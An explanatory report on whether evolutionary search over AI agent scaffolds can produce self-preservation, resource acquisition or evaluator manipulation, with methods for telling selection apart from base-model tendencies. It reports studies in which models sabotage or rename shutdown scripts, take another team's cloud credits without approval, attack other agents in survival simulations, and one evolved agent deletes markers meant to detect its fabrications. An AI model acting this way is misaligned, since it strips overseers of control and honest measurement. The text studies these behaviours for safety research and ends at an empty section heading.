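# Can selection among AI agent designs create self-preservation, resource acquisition or evaluator manipulation that the underlying model lacks?

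## What is being selected when agent scaffolds evolve around a fixed model?

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model act by running commands, editing files, keeping notes and calling other programs. In the last few years, researchers have begun to automate the design of that software. A search program produces many versions, scores each one on a set of tasks and builds new versions from those that score well, while the model stays the same. This is a kind of breeding, and it raises the question of whether it could produce agents that preserve themselves, gather resources or tamper with their own tests, even though the model does none of this by itself.

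Some bookkeeping has to come first, because what such a search copies is not quite the same as what it tests.

### The model and what surrounds it

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a pair, $(\theta, \Sigma)$, in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Here $\theta$ is the language model's weights, and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold, which many engineers now call a "harness". The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that determines what runs when. The agent's behavior depends on both $\theta$ and $\Sigma$. A search over scaffolds changes $\Sigma$ and leaves $\theta$ fixed.

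In this report, the base model is the model whose weights are held fixed. Elsewhere the term often means a network that has been trained only to predict text. The models in these searches are mostly assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that their makers have also trained to follow instructions and behave in certain ways, so every agent built on one inherits habits from it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started its search from a small coding agent with a short prompt, a shell tool for running commands and an editing tool. The prompt told the model where to find the code, what problem to fix and how to run the tests. The editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. To change one line in a file of two thousand, the model had to write out all two thousand again, and it could make a mistake in any of them. Replacing this tool with one that can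 swap one string for another leaves the model and the prompt unchanged, but the agent behaves differently and probably solves more problems.

Each scaffold in such a search is a variant, and whatever produces new variants from old ones is the mutation operator. In biology, mutations come from copying errors in DNA. Here they usually come from a language model instructed to improve a prompt or program, so unlike copying errors, they are informed guesses about what might help.

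### Lewontin's conditions

Does the evolution of agent scaffolds count as selection in the biologist's sense? In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, the individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, parents and offspring must be correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. While these principles hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin stated that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so they apply to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as to organisms.

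A search over scaffolds easily meets the first condition because the mutation operator keeps producing different prompts, tools and workflows. It meets the second by design, since the search program picks high-scoring variants as parents more often than low-scoring ones.

Each new variant inherits most of its parent's code, because it starts as a copy with one change. But Lewontin's criterion for heredity is a correlation in reproductive success between parent and offspring, which requires more than similar code, and a single bad edit can break a working program. In the search by Zhang and colleagues, only 51.3% of new variants could still edit code. Heredity is present here, but it is probably much less reliable than in most organisms.

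Natural selection can occur even when nothing dies. Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Similarly, several of the systems below keep nearly every working variant they produce, so a poor variant usually stays when a better one appears but has fewer descendants.

The base model meets none of the conditions. A run normally uses only one model to solve the tasks, so the model does not vary and selection cannot act on it, even though it is present at every test. A distinction from the philosophy of biology fits this case fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact as wholes with their environment and whose success there determines which replicators spread. In an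 evolving population of agents, the scaffold is the replicator, although the search program does the copying. The interactor is the scaffold and the model running together.

A search of this kind copies scaffolds according to how well each performs with one particular model, so selection can act on a trait that belongs to the combination rather than to the scaffold or the model alone. In a later restatement of the principles, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin wrote that "Any trait for which the three principles apply may be expected to evolve." For an agent, that means any behaviour that differs between scaffolds, passes from parent to child and affects the score, whether or not anyone intended the scoring rule to reward it.

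### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The best-documented example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang and colleagues. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would be an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then measures whether it helped.

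A run begins with one agent, the coding agent with the shell and the crude editing tool, and an archive that contains only this agent and its score. Each round then starts with the choice of a parent. Let $\alpha$ be the share of test tasks that an agent solves and $n$ the number of its children so far that can still edit code. The weight of the agent in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

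and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. (Agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw.) The first factor rewards performance, and quite steeply: an agent that solves half the tasks gets a weight of 0.5, one that solves a fifth gets about 0.047, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent if neither has children yet. The second factor holds the leaders back. Once the better agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about level. No agent's chance ever falls to zero for a poor score. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, have since borrowed this way of choosing parents for a search over optimisation algorithms.

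Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes a change to the agent. It receives the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed: the log, the submitted patch, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. Its instructions are to suggest one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not one specific to that task, and to write it as an issue report of the kind programmers file about software.

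The parent then receives this report as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to be fixed is its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running inside the parent's scaffold, makes the edit, and the edited copy is the child. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also powered the agents while they solved the test tasks. So the fixed model that ran in every test was also a large part of the mutation operator. This makes it harder to tell where a new behaviour came from, because a model can write its own tendencies into the scaffold before any selection takes place.

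Testing goes in stages to save money. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it still works. If it does, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive continues until it has attempted 200 in total. Testing on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages, has only two stages. Each agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that solve over 40% of them go on to a set of 50.

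Finally, the child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, however badly it scored. The system discards every other child, because an agent that cannot edit code cannot produce descendants. The agents cannot change the outer loop, which maintains the archive and chooses parents, because it lies outside the code they may rewrite.

### What the search achieved, and how old the numbers are

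Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified (SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had checked were solvable) rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent solved 30.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot run three times and got a mean of 40.7% on the smaller test set, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain there was not due to chance. The evolved scaffolds also raised the scores of other models, by widely varying amounts.

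The changes behind these gains are ordinary. The editing tool gained the ability to show selected lines and replace single strings. The workflow was extended to make several attempts at a problem and then call a model to pick the best. One edit in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent added a function that rejects the finished patch if it is empty or alters only test files, along with a setting that allows up to three retries. The descendant therefore tries again in cases where its ancestor would have submitted an empty patch and failed. Someone who knew only the agent's behaviour could fairly call the descendant more persistent than its ancestor, but the persistence comes from a few dozen lines of Python, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself had not changed.

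How much of this was selection? Zhang and colleagues ran three weakened versions of the system for comparison, with these best scores:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working version as parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

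The last row shows the version without an archive, in which the newest agent becomes the next parent whatever its score, as long as it can still edit code. This is close to mutation without selection for performance. Its score rose only from 20.0% to 23.0% on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because this version also has no population and one bad edit carries over to every later agent. Still, the result suggests that o1's suggestions and Claude's edits produced little improvement without a way to select the good ones.

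The absolute scores are now out of date. In April 2025 the best open, independently checked agent designed by humans solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, about the same as the evolved agent. By February 2026, *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) cited 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified for a successor of that human-designed agent running on GPT-5, and reported 71.0% for its own evolved agents. Much of the rise presumably comes from better models. SWE-bench is also public and popular, and Zhang and colleagues already thought in 2025 that its tasks were likely in the models' training data, so we can learn little about a scaffold from a high score today. Comparing two scaffolds that use the same model is more robust, because whatever the model remembers is available to both.

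### Later designs

Three successors change different parts of this loop, and each change affects what selection acts on.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, judges an agent by the pooled results of its whole clade (its line of descendants), not just by its own test score. The system uses Thompson sampling to decide where to branch next. It keeps a probability distribution over each clade's success rate, draws a random value from each distribution and expands the clade with the highest draw. This usually favours clades with good records but sometimes picks ones about which little is known. An agent with a mediocre score can thus become a frequent parent because its descendants do well. Selection can therefore favour traits that don't help the agent itself but make its offspring easier to improve.

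In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the part of the mutation operator in which o1 diagnoses a failure and proposes a remedy, and no agent could alter it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one fully editable program, so a variant can inherit a better way of making variants. The model stays frozen, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing parents stays fixed as well. Scores on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the earlier system had made. Features that emerged included a persistent memory and a routine for tracking performance across generations, neither of which was in the starting program.

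In one task from those experiments, the agent had to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, and its score rose from 0.0 to 0.71. The starting agent had scored zero because it did not return its answers in the required format. As Zhang and colleagues say, this was a failure of the interface, and part of the early improvement came from learning to use that format. Gains of this sort can be misread, because a scaffold can expose an ability the model already had, and on a graph this looks the same as the appearance of a new one.

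In Group-Evolving Agents, a child can pick up a technique from an agent that is not its ancestor. Weng and colleagues select parents in groups (of two, in their experiments) and give every member the whole group's pooled code changes, logs of attempted tasks, and failures. They choose parents by combining an agent's score with a measure of how unusual its set of solved tasks is. On SWE-bench Verified, the method reached 71.0%, against 56.7% for a re-run of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a comparable number of agents.

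However, the base model changed during that experiment. To save money, Weng and colleagues ran the first 20 rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the last 10 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% within the run therefore reflects both better scaffolds and a better model. The 14-point gap between this run and the re-run of the other system is more informative, because the other system switched models on a matching schedule.

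### Three tendencies, defined by behaviour

The traits at issue here are instrumental tendencies, which are patterns of behaviour that would help with a wide range of goals. An agent has such a tendency if it shows the behaviour repeatedly across tasks, so a single odd episode does not count. The term does not assume that the agent wants something and works out how to get it.

Self-preservation is a pattern of acting to keep oneself running, or to protect one's code and memory from deletion or change, when the task does not call for it. A hypothetical example is a coding agent that copies its program to a second directory at the start of every job so that a later clean-up will miss it.

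Resource acquisition means obtaining more computing power, money, access or permissions than the task needs. For example, a variant might start every job by searching the machine for passwords to other accounts, even when the job is only to correct a spelling mistake. The boundary is not sharp, but an agent that makes three attempts at each problem and keeps the best one would not count. It uses more computing power than its ancestor did, but it stays within its allotment and uses it on the task.

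Evaluator manipulation means raising the score by interfering with the measurement, or exploiting a flaw in it, instead of doing the task. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports an actual case, in which a variant scored on how rarely it fabricated tool outputs deleted the markers researchers used to detect the fabrications.

The definitions concern what the agent does, so they leave open which part of the agent is responsible. In the first example, the model might decide afresh in each job that making a backup copy would be prudent. Two lines in the start-up script could equally make the copy before the model reads anything. Both agents would show the same pattern, and a search that rewarded the pattern would reproduce both.

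## What would show that a tendency came from selection and not from the base model?

Suppose that after forty rounds of a search over coding agents, most of the agents copy their own program to a second directory before they start work. The agent that began the search was never seen doing this. Selection could explain the change, but there are other possible explanations. The base model may already have made such copies, but too rarely for anyone to notice, or it may make them readily whenever a prompt mentions backups. The model that writes the edits may tend to add backup code to any program it edits, in which case the copying would have spread even if the search had picked parents at random. Or one early agent may have acquired the habit by accident and happened to leave many descendants.

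All of these possibilities lead to much the same final population, so studying the final agents more closely won't show which one occurred. Telling them apart requires comparisons with other runs. It also requires some agreement on what it means for the base model to lack a tendency, because the two sides of the dispute tend to define this differently.

### What "absent from the base model" can mean

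A behaviour is absent in the weakest sense if nobody has seen it under the default scaffold, where the search starts. For example, the starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine lacked the retries that appeared later, but this doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unable to retry. One line in the prompt telling it to check its patch would probably have been enough to make it do so.

A stronger claim is that no prompt in some stated class produces the behaviour. The class has to be stated because nobody can test every possible prompt. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). The prompts set the model up as an assistant with various personalities, working in sales, medicine and other fields. The researchers then asked the model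 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself and moving its own weights or important information elsewhere. One question was whether to go ahead with changes that would temporarily shut it down. If the model had preferred the harmless answer to that question under all 100,000 prompts, this would have shown that self-preservation was absent for that question and that class of prompts. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in more open-ended work.

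Instead of sampling prompts, researchers can search for one that elicits the behavior. Jones and colleagues note that the search may find a prompt too odd to come up in practice, or may miss one that exists. The odd prompt is a false alarm for ordinary deployment, but it may not be one in an evolving population, because evolutionary search also selects prompts that score well, whether or not a person would ever have written them.

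In the strongest sense, a tendency comes from selection when the assembled program shows it but no single model call does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses the clearest example, best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from an unchanged model, scores each with an imperfect automatic judge and returns the one with the highest score. Each answer is an ordinary sample from the model. But as n grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer that the judge overrates, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. The true quality of the winning answer typically rises at first and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. The program as a whole exploits its judge, although no model call contains anything that looks like an attempt to do so.

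*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) shows formally that a designer who gives different objectives to many copies of one model and combines their outputs can get a result that no single copy could produce. Under other conditions, combining the outputs adds nothing.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents built on the same model, using jobs in which the profitable answer conflicted with the ethical one. On consulting proposals, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point scale of adherence to Anthropic's published guidelines, and 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the job lost track of constraints on the whole. However, this doesn't show that every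 individual call was free of misaligned behavior. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of several such studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

People who think selection can create new tendencies usually start from the weakest sense. They argue that the search must have made the difference, because the evolved agent shows a behaviour that the first agent didn't. People who think a fixed model limits what its agents can do tend to reply with the prompt-class sense: if some prompt would have produced the behaviour, then the model had it already and the search only found the prompt. For a search that varies only prompts, this reply is true by definition, since the search can't find a behaviour that no prompt in the class produces. But even if the right prompt would always have produced the behaviour,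 an agent that goes from doing something once in a million jobs to doing it in every job has changed in a way that matters to whoever runs it.

The more ambitious case for selection needs the call-level sense, in which the behaviour belongs to the whole program. Rana and Singh (2026) take roughly this position in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, arguing that a risk assessment should examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities and biases. However, if a start-up script makes the backup copies, no call during the agent's work shows the behaviour, but a model probably wrote the script in an earlier round, and that call is also part of the history.

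### How little a clean test proves

Researchers usually establish the weakest kind of absence by running the starting agent many times and finding no cases. The rule of three gives the strength of such a result. If the true rate of a behaviour is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

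$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. So after 1,000 trials without a single case, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

An evolutionary search runs its agents far more often than a test of 1,000 trials does. If 80 variants, about the number in a Darwin Gödel Machine search, each attempt 60 tasks, the search contains 4,800 agent runs. (This simplifies the real system's staged testing.) A rate of 0.3% would produce about 14 cases, though that rate is the pessimistic end and the true rate may well be zero. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 38% chance of appearing somewhere in the search, but a test of 1,000 trials would miss it nine times out of ten. To be 95% confident that the rate is low enough for the search to produce fewer than one case on average, the researchers would need 14,400 clean trials of the starting agent,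 three times as many as the search contains.

Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. For trials that report none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using the rule of three and asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the trial followed and for how long. The question about detection applies directly to agents, since a thousand runs provide no evidence about whether an agent makes backup copies of itself if nobody checked the disk for them.

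Fourteen scattered cases do not yet establish a tendency. Selection can act on the behaviour only if some scaffolds bring it out more often than others, because a child agent inherits its parent's code but not the chance results of its parent's runs. A clean test of the starting agent is least informative on this point, since it measures the rate under only one scaffold.

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled output for a given query shows the behaviour. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably with the size of the set. If $p$ is the elicitation probability and $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, then the value of $\psi$ reached by only the top $1/n$ of queries rises roughly linearly with $\log n$. They started with sets of system prompts under which the model never preferred the misaligned answer, and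 used this trend to forecast how common prompts that made it prefer that answer would be. Their forecasts were off by about a factor of ten on average, compared with more than ten thousand for a simpler method. That is impressive for such an extrapolation, but far too imprecise to certify that a behaviour is absent.

Measuring very low rates directly is possible but takes a lot of computation. *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts to get reliable data on behaviours such as swearing or slipping into Chinese. It used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that answers in a single call. Nobody is likely to do this with a coding agent that needs many model calls for each job.

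If the starting agent makes no backup copies in 1,000 jobs and the evolved agent makes them in 50 of 1,000 similar jobs, the evolved agent almost certainly makes them at a higher rate. This comparison shows that the behavior changed, but not what caused the change.

### Running the search without selection

The most direct way to isolate the effect of selection is to run a neutral control, which keeps the same starting population, copying and mutation operator but lets chance decide which agents survive and reproduce. Mutation bias alone is enough to explain backup copies if they become just as common in the neutral runs, but not if they spread only in the selected runs.

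Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, an experiment on agents that differ only in their system prompts. In each round of the neutral condition, they replaced two randomly chosen agents out of twenty with mutated copies of randomly chosen parents. Every replacement introduces a new mutation, so they set turnover to match or exceed the average in the conditions with selection. A slower control would have accumulated fewer mutations and understated their effect. Without selection, the agents' average accuracy at arithmetic drifted from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but someone without the control could easily have credited a similar rise to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an earlier study of cooperation among language-model agents, by Vallinder and Hughes, had no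 way to rule out such drift.

How informative a neutral control is depends on the number of independent runs and on what information the mutation operator receives. Agents in one run descend from each other, so they are not independent observations. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run as a single data point, and a search repeated only once or twice gives very little to compare, however many agents it contains. For the same reason, the rule of three is unreliable when applied to a whole population of related agents. Their mutation operator received only an instruction to rewrite a prompt with variation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the edits respond to records of failed tasks, so they are already meant to raise the score. A neutral control for that system should keep the failure records, because removing them would remove the informed editing along with the selection.

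Even a careful neutral control can't tell whether selection favoured the tendency itself or some other trait that happened to come with it.

### Changing who writes the edits

A neutral control measures the mutation operator's biases but does not remove them. Testing whether a result depends on those biases requires repeating the search with a different operator.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, solved the tasks. If the agents had started to make backup copies, one could have repeated the run with o3-mini as the editor and checked whether the copies still appeared. If they did, that would count against the idea that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written its own habit into the agents. The comparison run in which the starting agent made all the edits doesn't answer this question, because the same model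 did the editing there as well.

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so two of them may well share a tendency. Making the edits with a program that contains no model would be more conclusive. This is fairly easy for prompts, because the program could delete, duplicate and recombine sentences from a fixed stock. It's much harder for Python code, because random edits nearly always break the code and the search would need vastly more variants. If a tendency spread under selection with such crude edits, but not in the neutral control, the editor would be an unlikely cause.

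### Swapping the model and the scaffold

The remaining suspects are the base model and the scaffold, and here the obvious experiment is to exchange them one at a time.

Putting the original model back into its original scaffold tests whether the behaviour was there from the start or the model has since changed. A model with fixed weights shouldn't change, but people who use one over the internet depend on the provider to keep it the same, and Weng and colleagues switched models partway through their search. The test needs the same tasks and as many trials as the evolved agent gets, and it should start without any notes the evolved agent has saved. If the evolved agent makes backup copies and the original agent doesn't, the model alone doesn't account for them.

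Moving the evolved scaffold onto another model tests whether the tendency depends on a peculiarity of the model used in the search. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They took the starting agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run, replaced the model in each, and tested the new combinations on 200 tasks. With the original scores for comparison, the shares of tasks solved were:

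| Model inside the agent | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

So the experiment is feasible and informative. The selected scaffold clearly improves scores with other models too, but the gain depends on the model. It is 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 with o3-mini. (If the two o3-mini scores are independent, the 10-point gain is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real.) The three models score nearly the same in the starting scaffold, so testing them only there would not have revealed this difference.

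These results concern only skill. The transfer test didn't count backup copies, password searches or tampered tests, so it doesn't show whether an instrumental tendency would also transfer between models. If one did, a quirk of the original model would no longer explain it, although a habit common to all the models still might. For behaviour that is entirely in the code, such as the start-up script, researchers can run a simpler check by replacing the model with a dummy that returns a fixed reply and seeing whether the copies still appear.

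Zhang and colleagues also tested agents from each benchmark's run on the other benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, up from the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less, solving 24.5% of SWE-bench compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Testing for a tendency in the same way would help separate a general habit from a trick that works on only one test.

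One swap is not enough, because the same scaffold can change two models' behavior in opposite directions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds. One scaffold, "map-reduce", splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and merges the answers. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

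Part of a shift in measured safety between scaffolds may come from the test format rather than a change in behaviour. The map-reduce scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before the separate calls saw the question, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats alone moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods. Counting actions, such as files copied or tests edited, is therefore a more reliable way to compare scaffolds than relying on the model's answers to questions about itself.

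### Tracing the behaviour to an edit

These comparisons show what a tendency depends on, and an agent's lineage can show how it arose. Zhang and colleagues recorded the changes behind each agent in their archive, so in principle one can trace an agent that makes backup copies back to the first ancestor that made them, and read the edit that produced that ancestor. Running the ancestor and its parent on the same tasks tests whether the edit caused the behavior, and removing the edit from a late descendant tests whether the behavior still depends on it.

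The history of edits also helps show what selection contributed. If one edit introduced the complete behaviour, the mutation operator created it and selection at most spread it. If the behaviour took five edits, none of which would have produced it alone, and each spread because it raised the score, then selection helped create the behaviour, because without it the five edits would probably never have accumulated in one agent.

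A tendency can appear in the winning lineage without selection having favored it. Twice along the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, an agent scored worse than its parent and still left descendants. An edit can therefore survive in the best agent even if it lowered the score when it first appeared. Chance can also make a tendency common. In the neutral runs by Pilgrim and colleagues, where nothing was rewarded, descendants of the most successful of the twenty founders still made up 32% of the final population on average. Any odd phrase in that founder's prompt would have had a good chance of becoming common. Ruling out chance requires repeated runs in which the same tendency arises from different ancestors.

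### A checklist for the evidence

No experiment so far has made all of these comparisons for an instrumental tendency. The following questions help to judge how far a given result goes:

- In which sense was the behaviour absent: unseen under the starting scaffold, out of reach of a stated class of prompts, or missing from every model call?
- How many times did the researchers run the starting agent, and is $3/n$ well below the rate in the evolved agents?
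- Did they run a neutral control, and did they repeat both kinds of run often enough to compare them?
- What wrote the edits, and does the behaviour still appear when something else writes them?
- Does the behaviour follow the evolved scaffold to several other models, and stop when the original model returns to the original scaffold?
- Can anyone point to the edit where it began, and does it disappear when they take that edit out?

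## Do current base models lack these tendencies to begin with?

Showing that selection created a tendency requires a base model without it. Such a model is hard to find for evaluator manipulation, because nearly every recent model tested cheats on some kind of test. The evidence on self-preservation and resource acquisition is more mixed. Several models show something like these tendencies in simulations or under pressure, while a few have shown neither in tests of a reasonable size. None of these studies used evolutionary search to design the agents, so the agents' behavior comes from the model combined with an ordinary prompt and set of tools.

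### Survival in simulated worlds

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents roam a grid and compete for food. Each agent used one unit of energy per step if it stayed put and two if it moved, gained 50 from every energy source it reached, and died when its energy ran out. It could also send messages, give energy away, kill a nearby agent and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The prompt listed these rules but set no goal. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

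In the harshest trials, two agents were side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of its trials. The published means and standard deviations fit only six trials per condition, so 83.3% is probably five trials out of six.

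In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told the agent to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the only route crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. The researchers conclude that self-preservation can override a task. However, the models that always obeyed advanced only about 7 cells on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, so their agents probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that turned back may have done so because it judged the task impossible.

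Masumori and Ikegami think that models pick up survival-oriented reasoning from human writing. The behaviour could also be role-play, because the prompt offers killing as an option and asks the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which invites the model to continue a survival story. With one added sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks were more than game-playing. The drop could just as well show how easily the wording changes the model's role, and it might be chance, since there were only six trials per condition (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.08). Whether the model is role-playing matters little for a search over scaffolds, because later scaffolds can inherit the prompt that elicits the role.

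In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) ran a similar world with sixteen agents, all Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that the Darwin Gödel Machine used in its SWE-bench search. Each agent had to consume a fixed amount of food per turn. The agents completed 11 or 12 trades per game when this requirement was 2, 29 when it was 5, and 8 when it was 7. Attacks fell from about 80 per game at the lowest food requirement to 19 at the highest, mostly because the agents died sooner. As a share of all actions, attacks fell much less, from roughly 12% to 9%. Pasichnyk attributes the cooperation, aggression, hoarding and reproduction in these games to the "pretrained policy", meaning the dispositions that the model already had from training. Most settings had only one run, so the evidence that trade rises and then falls is weak, but aggression appeared in every survival game at these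 food requirements.

Selection among variants can't explain the behaviour in either study. In the Sugarscape starvation trials, all agents had the same instructions and none had enough resources to reproduce. Pasichnyk's survival games had no reproduction, and each game started afresh. One separate game allowed reproduction and produced three offspring, but it had no attacks. The offspring inherited numerical attributes such as strength rather than different prompts or code.

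### Avoiding shutdown and taking resources

Both simulations make survival the central subject of the prompt, so they don't closely resemble a coding agent's normal work. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, used a more ordinary task. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

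Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment. When told in advance to accept shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other 16%, it explored the file system, read the shutdown script, renamed it or tried to make it unusable. Exploring alone counted as non-compliance, so the sabotage rate was below 16%. The team suspected that the model couldn't tell whether finishing the maths or accepting shutdown took priority. When they rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown did, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, even in a version where it would be wiped and replaced. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

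The ambiguity explanation is disputed. Palisade had separately tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. One critic argued in the comments on the post that the model had still reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and that explicit instructions only outweighed this reasoning in the one case they covered. A defender replied that wanting to finish a particular task is a narrow reason to avoid shutdown and is little evidence of a general drive.

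The defender seems right about the evidence, because a single environment can't establish a pattern across tasks. But the critic's point matters more in an evolutionary search, where a mutation operator that rewrites prompts could delete the clarifying sentence.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the broadest of these measurements. It tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a virtual machine is about to be decommissioned before the agent has submitted its analysis, and the agent can request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, a team is running out of cloud credits, and the agent can take some from a different team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and a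 later review of the transcripts supported 83 of these cases. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each.

The experiment addresses several of the earlier objections. Most conditions stated the rule clearly, and making it vague raised the shortcut rate by only 4.8 percentage points. None of the baseline prompts threatened the model with replacement, and describing the task as critical did not change the rate. Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent tried the official route first. On role-play, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned being tested, and only one of those agents took the shortcut, although a model may suspect a test without writing so.

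These cases still fall somewhat short of the tendencies defined earlier. An agent that keeps a machine running to submit its analysis is protecting the task at least as much as itself, and one that takes another team's credits without any right to them may take only what the job needs. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless for the task than when it was useful.

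### Cheating on tests

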